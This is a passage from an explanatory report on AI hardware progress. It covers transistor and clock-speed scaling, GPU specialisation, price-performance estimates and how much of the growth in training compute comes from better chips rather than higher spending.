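computations per second = computations per joule × power in watts.

If a 100-megawatt data centre replaced all its hardware after ten years, the new machines could do 83 times as much computing on the same power at the old rate of improvement in energy efficiency, and 14 times as much at the new rate. Achieving the 83-fold increase at the new rate would take about 570 megawatts, almost six times as much power.

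Efficiency also has a physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases a bit. Today's chips use less than a million times this minimum, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, which would take about 52 years at 2.6 years each. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) sees room for nearer-term gains from better software and smaller switches, but expects that achieving them will require changes in how companies organise their work and make money, as well as new technology.

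## Why do AI chips still improve as Moore's law slows?

AI chips have kept improving mainly because designers get more calculations out of each transistor and put more silicon into each product. Smaller transistors still help, but since about 2005 they have brought little increase in clock speed, and the number on a chip now grows more slowly than Moore's law predicts. Some of the methods that replaced faster clocks can be repeated in every generation, but others, such as storing numbers in fewer bits, can produce only a few more gains.

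### Why clock speeds stalled

Under Dennard scaling, engineers lowered a chip's voltages whenever they shrank its transistors. This included the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on. A little current leaks through even below the threshold, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts increases the leakage roughly tenfold, whatever the transistor's size.

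If engineers cut a transistor's threshold voltage by 30 percent in each of three generations, it falls from 0.7 volts to 0.24 volts, and leakage grows about 40,000-fold (10^4.6). By the early 2000s, leakage made up a large part of a fast chip's power use. Engineers could not keep the threshold fixed and lower only the supply voltage, because a transistor switches slowly when the supply is barely above its threshold. As a result, supply voltages levelled off near 1 volt.

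Current also leaked through the gate's insulation. According to The Shape of Code, this leakage becomes significant when the insulation is less than about seven atoms thick. Around 2007 chipmakers began using insulation based on hafnium oxide, which lets the gate control the channel just as well through a thicker layer. This reduced gate leakage but did not let chipmakers resume lowering the voltage.

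With the voltage fixed, power per unit area rises with each generation, as it did when chips stayed at 5 volts. Multiplying every dimension by 0.7 cuts the energy of each switch to only 70 per cent of its previous value, compared with 34 per cent under Dennard's rules. Since 2.04 times as many transistors fit in the same area, power per unit area rises by 43 per cent even at the old clock speed (2.04 × 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Designers had already made chips hotter than they would have been under Dennard's rules, because they roughly doubled the clock speed in each generation, partly by splitting instructions into smaller steps.

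*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the practical limit on clock speed at around 4 GHz and connects it with Intel's 2004 cancellation of two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Writers date the end of Dennard scaling from 2004 to 2007, depending on whether they look at cancelled products, heat or the clock speeds of chips on sale.

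### Is Moore's law over?

Transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended. People still disagree about whether Moore's law has ended too, partly because they count different things.

In October 2026, Koomey presented new evidence from a database of processors that he and colleagues at MIT have spent about two years building. The database will also include the GPU data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected. The graph he presented covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, from 1975 to 2025. It compares the average number of transistors per chip each year with a line that doubles every two years, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

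The average is a geometric mean, so a few enormous chips don't dominate it. It measures typical processors well but is a weaker test of Moore's 1975 forecast, which concerned the most complex chips. If manufacturers sold more small, cheap processors, the average could fall below the forecast even while the largest chips still met it. The team planned to release the database in November, so other researchers could not yet check the result when Koomey announced it.

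The largest chips provide a second test of Moore's law. Doubling the Intel 4004's 2,300 transistors every two years from 1971 gives 218 billion in 2024 and 309 billion in 2025. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists 208 billion transistors for Nvidia's B100, a 2024 design, and 184 billion for Apple's M3 Ultra, from 2025. The B100 nearly matches the projection, and the M3 Ultra is less than one doubling below it. But each product combines two dies, or separate pieces of silicon, in one package. A single B100 die has 104 billion transistors, about one doubling below the projection, and a single M3 Ultra die has 92 billion, nearly two doublings below.

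Defenders of Moore's law usually count all the transistors in a package. In 2022 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said that the law was alive and well, and that the number of transistors in a package would grow from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. Even that target implies doubling only every 2.4 years. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had declared the law dead a few days earlier. Neither was neutral, since Intel wanted support for expensive new factories and Huang was defending the prices of Nvidia's latest graphics cards.

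Counting the transistors in a whole package makes Moore's law too easy to satisfy. The chipmaker Cerebras sells a processor that takes up most of an uncut wafer. Its second version, from 2021, has 84 dies and 2.6 trillion transistors. That is about 34 times as many transistors as Moore's law predicts for that year, although the processor was not made with the most advanced manufacturing process. Under Moore's law, the extra transistors should also come at little extra cost. A second die costs about as much to make as the first, so adding it doubles the transistor count without making each transistor cheaper.

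Another defence relies on total computing power. *High-Performance Statistical Computing (HPSC)* (2025) finds that the power of leading supercomputers has doubled every 1.5 to 2 years since the early 1990s, "mirroring Moore's Law". But supercomputers also contain more chips and cost more than they used to, so their growth in power is poor evidence about transistors.

*Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of chips made from materials a few atoms thick, holds that Moore's law no longer governs the scaling of modern transistors, but uses it as a yardstick for the new materials. The first processor made from these materials had 115 transistors in 2017, so doubling every two years would give 1,840 by 2025. Transistor counts in the three processors that researchers have demonstrated show comparable growth. But these processors run at about a hundredth of the speed of early silicon chips with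 similar transistor counts, such as the 4004, so they will not replace silicon soon.

On this evidence, the number of transistors on a die still grows with each generation, but more slowly than before. Manufacturers make up part of the difference by putting more dies in each package.

### Doing more calculations at once

When designers could no longer make one core much faster, they put several on each chip. A core is a part of a processor that carries out its own instructions. The power it uses to switch its transistors is proportional to the clock speed multiplied by the square of the voltage. If both fall by 20 per cent, that power falls by about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Two of these slower cores use about as much power as one fast core and can do 1.6 times as much work. Recent processors have 16, 32 or more cores, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*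 (2026).

GPUs take this much further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units. These units help only if a program can divide its work among them, and AI programs can. Their main calculation is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers to produce a third. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids gives a million results, and a chip can calculate each one without waiting for the others.

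Having many identical units also helps with manufacturing defects. The full design behind Nvidia's H100 has 18,432 units for 32-bit arithmetic, but the versions on sale use 16,896 or 14,592 of them. Nvidia can switch off faulty units and still sell the chip, which makes very large dies practical. Designers can add more units whenever they have more transistors, so this source of improvement is repeatable. But its pace is limited by how fast the supply of transistors grows, and every extra unit produces heat.

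### Circuits for matrix multiplication

An ordinary GPU unit performs one multiplication and one addition in each clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that only do matrix arithmetic. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and added a third grid in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. One instruction starts the calculation, and the circuit reads each number in the first two grids once and uses it four times. As a result, less of the chip's power goes into handling instructions and moving data.

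Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Tensor Cores and built-in support for 16-bit numbers together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. AMD added similar circuits in 2020 and Intel in 2022. A company can make this change only once. Later Tensor Cores reduce the overhead further by handling larger grids, but each reduction leaves less to gain from the next.

Designers also made room on the chip by giving up features that AI does not need. Scientific simulations often use 64-bit numbers, but Nvidia's B300 of 2025 has very few circuits for them. AMD's best chip of that year has a peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic 63 times that of the B300. Nvidia can use the freed space for AI, but this is a one-time gain.

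Since 2020, Tensor Cores have also been able to skip some multiplications by zero. If at least two of every four numbers in a grid are zero, the theoretical speed doubles. Many models do not fit this pattern, and Nvidia would need a pattern with more zeros to get another doubling.

### Shorter numbers

AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8 and now sometimes 4. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, because the circuits are smaller and the memory can deliver twice as many numbers per second. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained built-in support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and for 4-bit in 2024. Epoch AI, which keeps data on more than 180 AI chips, notes that developers have adopted the shorter formats as hardware designed for them became available.

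Halving the length of numbers three times, from 32 bits to 4, makes a chip about eight times as fast but reduces precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Chips make up for some of the loss by storing a scale factor for each small block of numbers, so the same 16 values can represent large numbers in one block and small ones in another. But converting numbers to a shorter format takes extra work and can make a model less accurate.

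Using fewer bits per number is the clearest case of a gain that will run out. Today's 4-bit formats can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1, and the loss of accuracy may make even those steps impractical.

Shorter numbers also let chips use less energy per operation than the supposed physical minimum. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives the typical estimate of that minimum for ordinary silicon chips, about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules). Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply that a B300 running at its rated power of 1,100 watts, which can do 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, uses 79 femtojoules for each one, compared with 244 for an 8-bit operation. A 4-bit operation involves much less switching, so a single limit for all operations means little.

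### More dies and faster links

The machines that print chips can expose only a small area of the wafer at a time, roughly 26 by 33 millimetres, and Nvidia's largest dies have come close to that size. Nvidia therefore joined two dies in the B100 and B200, part of its 2024 Blackwell generation, with a connection fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. Earlier Nvidia GPUs such as the K80 also had two dies, but the link between them was much slower.

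Manufacturers can repeat this step by joining three or four dies. Each extra die adds manufacturing cost and heat, so it raises a chip's performance much more than its performance per dollar. The power rating of Nvidia's top data-centre GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

Many models are too large for one GPU, so developers split them across several. These GPUs must exchange results and often wait for one another, and faster links between them reduce the waiting. If a GPU waits 40 per cent of the time, removing all the delay makes it at most 1.67 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). Each generation of GPUs can have faster links, but the benefit shrinks because there is less waiting left to remove.

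NVIDIA says that a system of 72 linked GB300 GPUs can run up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as its older H200. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task, such as fixing a software bug. The company attributes the gain to the links between GPUs, 4-bit and 8-bit number formats, and better software. The 20-fold figure is a best case, for one model and one required response speed.

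Software can matter as much as a new chip. In a comparison of benchmark results, The Decoder reports that Nvidia improved performance 2.7-fold through software alone, while AMD gained 3.1-fold from a new generation of chips. Someone who compared only the speed of finished systems could easily mistake Nvidia's gain for progress in hardware.

### How fast performance has grown

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the combined effect of these changes on the rated speed of individual GPUs by fitting exponential trends to data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Performance grew faster than Moore's law in both 16-bit arithmetic (62 per cent a year, doubling every 1.43 years) and 32-bit arithmetic (51 per cent a year, doubling every 1.67 years).

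Performance in 64-bit arithmetic helps to show the effect of specialising in AI. It doubled every 2.05 years among GPUs with many 64-bit circuits, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, and every 3.79 years among those with few. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia was taking space from these circuits to use for AI.

Rahman reported Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 16-bit performance grew by only 36 per cent a year. That estimate covered more manufacturers and more kinds of chip, and it tracked matrix circuits separately from ordinary ones, so the jump from ordinary units to Tensor Cores did not count as growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues include the jump because both kinds of circuit compete for the same space on a chip. Their method better describes what buyers of Nvidia GPUs gained in the past, but Epoch AI's is a safer guide to the future because the jump will not happen again.

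Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that their trends will continue, since many of the gains came from short-term measures such as using numbers with fewer bits and adding extra dies. They also used theoretical peak speeds, which a GPU can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its power rating.

### Huang's law

Nvidia reports much faster progress. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs' AI performance grows far faster than Moore's law. In 2024 Nvidia presented a version of the law in which performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the 2016 P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. This implies growth of 138 per cent a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years.

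Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this version rests on only five GPUs or chip designs and mixes number formats. The P100's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the B200's is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications. The comparison overstates past progress, and it is a worse basis for predictions because number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. The estimate assumes that each halving of number length doubles the speed, and it uses transistor counts of 15.3 billion for the P100 and 208 billion for the B200's two dies combined.

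| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 | 2.0 |
| A second die | 2 | 1.0 |
| More transistors on each die | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Matrix circuits, clock speed and everything else | 9.7 | 3.3 |

The factors multiply to the thousandfold gain. Without the first two rows, the gain is about 130-fold, which is still one doubling every 14 months. More transistors on each die supplied less than three of the ten doublings, or one every 2.9 years. The last row is the gain that the other rows don't explain, so it also includes any errors in the assumptions. Of the five factors, Nvidia can readily repeat only the second die and the growth in transistors per die, and the second die does little to reduce the cost of computing.

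### What a dollar buys

Nvidia's prices have risen along with performance, so buyers have gained less than the speeds suggest. Epoch AI estimated the average price-performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip × number sold) ÷ Σ (price of each chip × number sold).

The calculation covers 24 kinds of chip and gives more weight to those on which buyers spend more. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score, which avoids the main fault of Huang's law. The correction is imperfect, because the B300's rated speed is 3.1 times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, which makes its score 56 per cent higher at 4 bits.

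By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval is 36 to 66 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years. The estimate uses only 12 quarters of data and depends on the method. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, or about 40 per cent a year.

Growth was also very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and similar chips. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 accounted for 20 per cent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 per cent a year later. Once nearly all buyers have switched, this source of growth stops until the next generation arrives.

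Performance per dollar is hard to compare between manufacturers because Epoch AI used different kinds of prices for their chips. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, because they had mostly kept the chips for their own data centres. For Nvidia's chips, it used sale prices, which include Nvidia's large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 on these figures, but an outside customer would probably have to pay more for the TPU than Google does.

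The estimate also uses peak speeds and one typical price for most chips, and it leaves out the rest of the server. It stops at the end of 2025, before most of the recent rise in memory prices.

Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 of 2016 with the GB300 of 2025 suggests a similar rate over a longer period. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price.

A 200-fold increase in performance over nine years is growth of about 80 per cent a year. Prices rose by about 21 per cent a year, so performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year (1.80 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.49). The exact match with the trend since 2023 is partly luck, because the result depends heavily on which two chips one compares.

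### When useful output grows faster than rated speed

Peak speed can also understate progress. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, Jason Li compared the AI chips sold worldwide up to the second quarter of 2025 with those sold up to the same quarter of 2026. Their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Both figures include the effect of selling more chips. Dividing the second by the first removes that effect and gives a 77 per cent rise in capacity per unit of peak speed.

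The second measure is an estimate of how many requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. Agents often make requests like this because they add small steps to a long record of their work. The estimate depends on peak speed, but also on the size and speed of the memory, the links between chips and support for low-precision numbers. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. Blackwell chips supplied 73 per cent of the total capacity for agents but only half of the peak speed.

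These are calculations from specifications, and actual performance can be much lower. When Epoch AI checked its model against a GB300 running the language model Kimi K3, the chip produced about half the predicted output. The growth rate would not change if the error were the same for every chip, but the error may be larger for newer systems if software needs more time to make full use of them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measures actual performance by running models on more than 1,000 chips. Its earlier tests used single requests with fixed lengths, and in 2026 it added realistic traffic from coding agents.

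Epoch AI expects growth in capacity for agents to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If the capacity added by new chips keeps growing at that rate, total capacity cannot continue to grow 4.6-fold a year. The improvement per GPU is also getting smaller. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, and its successor, Nvidia's VR200, will have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

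## How much of the growth in AI training compute comes from better chips?

Until about 2010, the compute used to train AI systems grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. It has since grown much faster than chips have improved, because developers have also bought more chips and run them for longer. In recent years, better chips have accounted for about a quarter of the growth in compute for the largest training runs, and higher spending for most of the rest.

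### A faster trend after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 100 milestone AI systems released between 1952 and 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (range 17 to 29), which is growth of 48 per cent a year. After 2010, it doubled in under six months (range 4 to 9), which is slightly more than a fourfold increase every year.

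The change came with the rise of deep learning, which uses models with many layers of adjustable numbers. Before then, growth matched Moore's law, as one would expect if researchers had fairly steady budgets and used better computers as they became available. But the estimate for those 58 years relies on only 19 systems.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had reported even faster growth. Using 15 systems, it found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than 11-fold growth a year. A later analysis found much slower growth from 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go.

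Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and the use of a single trend line. From late 2015, large companies trained a few models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. A single trend line is too steep if it starts with ordinary models and ends with these very large ones, and too flat if it starts with the very large ones. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to the very large models and found a doubling time of about ten months. However, they had only 16 such models and chose which ones to include by judgement.

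In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as much data. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, more slowly than before. One possible reason is that early deep learning experiments used little of the computing power researchers already had, so they could grow quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation. The growth rate also depends on which models are counted, and including two versions of AlphaGo lowers it to 3.3-fold a year.

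The trend nonetheless predicted the training compute of later models fairly well. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, it would reach between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Along this trend, compute has risen about 10,000-fold in total, which takes slightly less than six years at this rate. Moore's law would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about seven in the same time.

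### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The training compute of a model is the product of four quantities:

training compute = peak speed of each chip × number of chips × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three grew for frontier models released since 2018. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its estimates.

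| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Range | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.76 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.61 | 33% |

The shares come from logarithms. Adding the percentage increases (41, 69 and 53) gives 163 per cent, but multiplying the factors gives 3.65, an increase of 265 per cent. The difference arises because each factor also multiplies the gains from the other two, so there is no obvious way to divide the total among them. Logarithms solve this by turning the multiplication into addition:

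ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 = 0.344 + 0.525 + 0.425 = 1.294.

Faster chips account for 0.344 ÷ 1.294, or 27 per cent, of the growth. The same calculation gives the other two shares, and the three add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since faster chips contribute half a doubling out of nearly 1.9 each year.

The product of 3.65 is lower than the 4.17-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly, mainly because some data is missing. Developers may reveal how many chips they used but not how long they trained, or the reverse, so Epoch AI had to estimate each factor from a somewhat different set of models. When it used only models with all three figures, their product grew 4.27-fold a year, and the difference from 4.17 was not statistically significant.

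Utilisation does not seem to explain the gap, because the complete set of models reaches 4.27 without it. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would raise 3.65 to 4.0, but it had figures for only 22 models and so left utilisation out. Including it would have attributed about 7 per cent of the growth to utilisation.

The shares also depend on which models and years the analysis covers. If it covers the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of the growth. If it starts in 2017, the speed of each chip grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold. With the other two factors unchanged, that would raise the share from faster chips to about a third.

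### What a fixed budget would have bought

Chip speed alone can overstate how much a buyer gains from better hardware, because faster chips usually cost more. Suppose a new chip is three times as fast as the old one and costs twice as much. A developer with $20 million could buy 1,000 old chips at $20,000 each or 500 new ones at $40,000, and would get 1.5 times as much computing power from the new ones. That increase can be described as a tripling of chip speed with half as many chips, or as a 50 per cent improvement in price-performance with no change in spending.

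To separate hardware from spending, it is better to write:

training compute = compute per dollar × cost of the training run.

Training time is now part of the cost, because a developer that uses its chips for twice as long pays for twice as much use. Compute per dollar depends mainly on price-performance, though better utilisation also raises it.

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could use about 7 times as much compute after five years (1.49^5). Training compute actually grows fivefold a year, or about 3,000 times over five years (5^5). The remaining factor of about 425 has to come mostly from higher spending, with a smaller contribution from better utilisation.

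In logarithmic terms, better price-performance accounts for 25 per cent of the growth in training compute (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5). Epoch AI's price-performance estimate has an interval of 36 to 66 per cent a year, which gives a share of 19 to 31 per cent. The 25 per cent share is close to the 27 per cent for faster chips, but the two figures measure different things over different periods.

At a fixed budget, better hardware would take about 20 years to produce the growth in training compute that now takes five. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. If OpenAI had kept the cost of training at GPT-3's level and relied on hardware improving by 49 per cent a year, it would have matched GPT-4's training compute in late 2030 at the earliest, rather than early 2023.

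These calculations apply a rate measured between 2023 and 2025 to other years, so the dates are only illustrative. But no rate within Epoch AI's interval comes close to closing the gap.

### How fast training costs have risen

Estimates of developers' spending give a similar result. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. Together with a 49 per cent improvement in price-performance, that implies 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth it measures directly.

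*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier, lower estimate. Across 41 models, the cost of the final training run rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.0 to 2.9). This cost includes hardware and electricity but not staff.

A developer can use the same chips for many training runs, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value that the chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that a chip loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year as better ones appear. For a short run on new chips, their formula is approximately:

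cost of hardware = purchase price × training time in years × 0.32.

If a developer buys 1,000 chips for $30 million and trains a model on them for 90 days, the hardware cost of the run is about $2.4 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware and energy, although the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. The purchase price of the hardware used to train frontier models rose at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year.

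As a check, they also calculated the cost of the runs using cloud rental prices for chips. These costs were about twice as high on average but rose at nearly the same rate. They had to estimate the cost of Google's chips because Google does not sell them. Leaving out models trained on those chips raises the growth rate to about threefold a year. They projected that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

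If training costs rose 2.4-fold a year while training compute rose 4.2-fold, the compute from each dollar must have grown 1.75-fold a year. Spending would then account for 61 per cent of the growth, compared with about three-quarters on Epoch AI's newer figures. Spending is the larger part on both estimates, but the first is rough. Its two growth rates cover different years, and the 1.75 includes better utilisation and shorter number formats as well as cheaper chips.

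### AI supercomputers and worldwide capacity

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers, the machines that developers use for training. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They based their trends on the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025.

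The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so by this count better chips accounted for half of the growth. Their chips improved faster than AI chips in general because the owners of leading systems tend to buy the best available.

Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year. If performance grew 2.5-fold, each dollar bought only 1.3 times as much performance as a year earlier. By this measure, higher spending accounted for 70 per cent of the growth and better hardware for 30 per cent. These shares differ from the even split because the cost per chip, including the rest of the system, rose by almost 20 per cent a year (1.9 ÷ 1.6).

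Summit, a US government machine and the leading system of 2019, had 27,648 chips, cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts of power. Colossus, the leading system of 2025, was built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit at 35 times the cost. Performance per dollar improved less between these two systems than in the overall trend, possibly because public buyers often get discounts.

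Older kinds of supercomputer offer a rough comparison with the fixed-budget calculation, because governments paid for many of them and raised their budgets slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the speed of the fastest machine on the Top500, a list that ranks supercomputers by speed in 64-bit arithmetic, grew only 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. That is 6.4-fold over five years, similar to the 7-fold growth for an AI developer with a fixed budget. Slow budget growth only partly explains this pace, because these machines also benefited less from chips designed for AI.

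The performance of AI supercomputers grew more slowly than training compute partly because the 2.5-fold figure includes public systems and counts only 16-bit performance. Company-owned systems improved about threefold a year, measured in whichever common number format was fastest. Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year, and the two together give 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute. The largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so developers were not simply using up spare capacity on their machines.

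Pilz and colleagues' data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and their cost estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. The trend in the number of chips is more reliable than the trend in cost, because the researchers often had to estimate a supercomputer's cost from its chips.

Electricity use is a way to measure expansion without relying on prices. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for the most computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months, and the record for power capacity every ten months. Larger sites therefore account for about 70 per cent of the doublings (7 ÷ 10), and more energy-efficient chips account for most of the rest.

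OpenAI's expansion follows the same pattern. The company reported about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same period. Each watt therefore supplied about 1.8 times as much computing power after two years, a gain of roughly a third each year. Epoch AI calculated computing power from OpenAI's power figures, so this efficiency gain is not an independent measurement.

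Worldwide, the growth is slower and hardware contributes more to it. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the combined computing power of all the chips in use had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes an exceptional surge in 2023.

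If price-performance improved by 49 per cent a year, spending on chips would have had to grow 1.68-fold a year for new capacity to grow 2.5-fold. Spending would then account for 56 per cent of the growth and better hardware for 44 per cent. At the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for price-performance, hardware would account for slightly more than half. The claim that spending matters more is therefore well supported for the largest training runs but uncertain for the AI industry as a whole.

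### Would developers have spent as much without better chips?

Developers may spend more because chips are getting better. Dividing growth into separate shares for spending and hardware progress ignores this link. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million. After five years of fivefold annual growth in compute, a training run would cost about $17 billion if price-performance improved by 49 per cent a year, and $125 billion if it did not improve. Some developers might be able to pay $17 billion, but it is hard to imagine any of them paying $125 billion for a single model.

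Better chips also make expansion easier because they need less electricity for the same amount of computing. With chips and cooling no more efficient than Summit's, Colossus would have needed about 740 megawatts instead of 300. According to some outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic will each increase their power capacity by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in 2026. Because chips are also improving, Epoch AI infers that the two companies' computing power would grow about fourfold.

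Higher spending on AI chips also helps improve them, because it gives chipmakers more money to develop the next generation, as sales of memory chips and processors did in earlier decades. If AI budgets had not grown, price-performance might have improved by less than 49 per cent a year, and a fixed budget might have bought less than seven times as much compute after five years.

Cheaper computing did not necessarily cause the rise in spending. A 49 per cent improvement in price-performance cuts the price of a given amount of computing by a third. Falling prices alone could explain fivefold growth in training compute only if developers more than tripled their spending whenever the price fell by a third. Researchers did not respond this way before 2010, when computing also became much cheaper every year but training compute only kept pace with Moore's law.

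The timing of the 2023 surge also suggests causes other than better chips. New computing capacity grew roughly sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, although price-performance hardly improved between the start of 2023 and mid-2024. The H100 had gone on sale shortly before, so part of the surge may have been a delayed response to a better chip. But buyers would have had little reason to expand so quickly unless they also expected AI products to make money.

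Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth of AI supercomputers mainly to investment, which they describe as part of a cycle. Companies used these supercomputers to train models with commercial uses, such as GPT-3. The models attracted investors and customers, whose money paid for larger systems. Better chips made each round cheaper, but companies' decisions to spend more depended on what the models could do and whether people would pay for them.

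## Did cheaper computing cause the advances in AI?

Cheaper computing made the main advances in AI affordable, but researchers also needed training data and methods that could use the extra computing power. How much of the progress can be attributed to hardware depends on whether those methods would have been developed, or would have worked, without cheaper computing.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, makes the strongest case that cheaper computing drove the advances in AI. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have always proved most effective in the end. He attributes this ultimately to a generalised Moore's law, the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing.

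Sutton describes a repeated pattern. Researchers improve a program by building in their own knowledge of a subject, but its progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. A breakthrough then comes from a program that relies on search, which means trying out many possibilities, or on learning from data or experience.

Researchers keep building expert knowledge into their programs, even though this approach eventually loses, because it produces results sooner. Suppose that expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a program without that knowledge catches up on the same budget in 6.6 years, which is longer than most research projects last.

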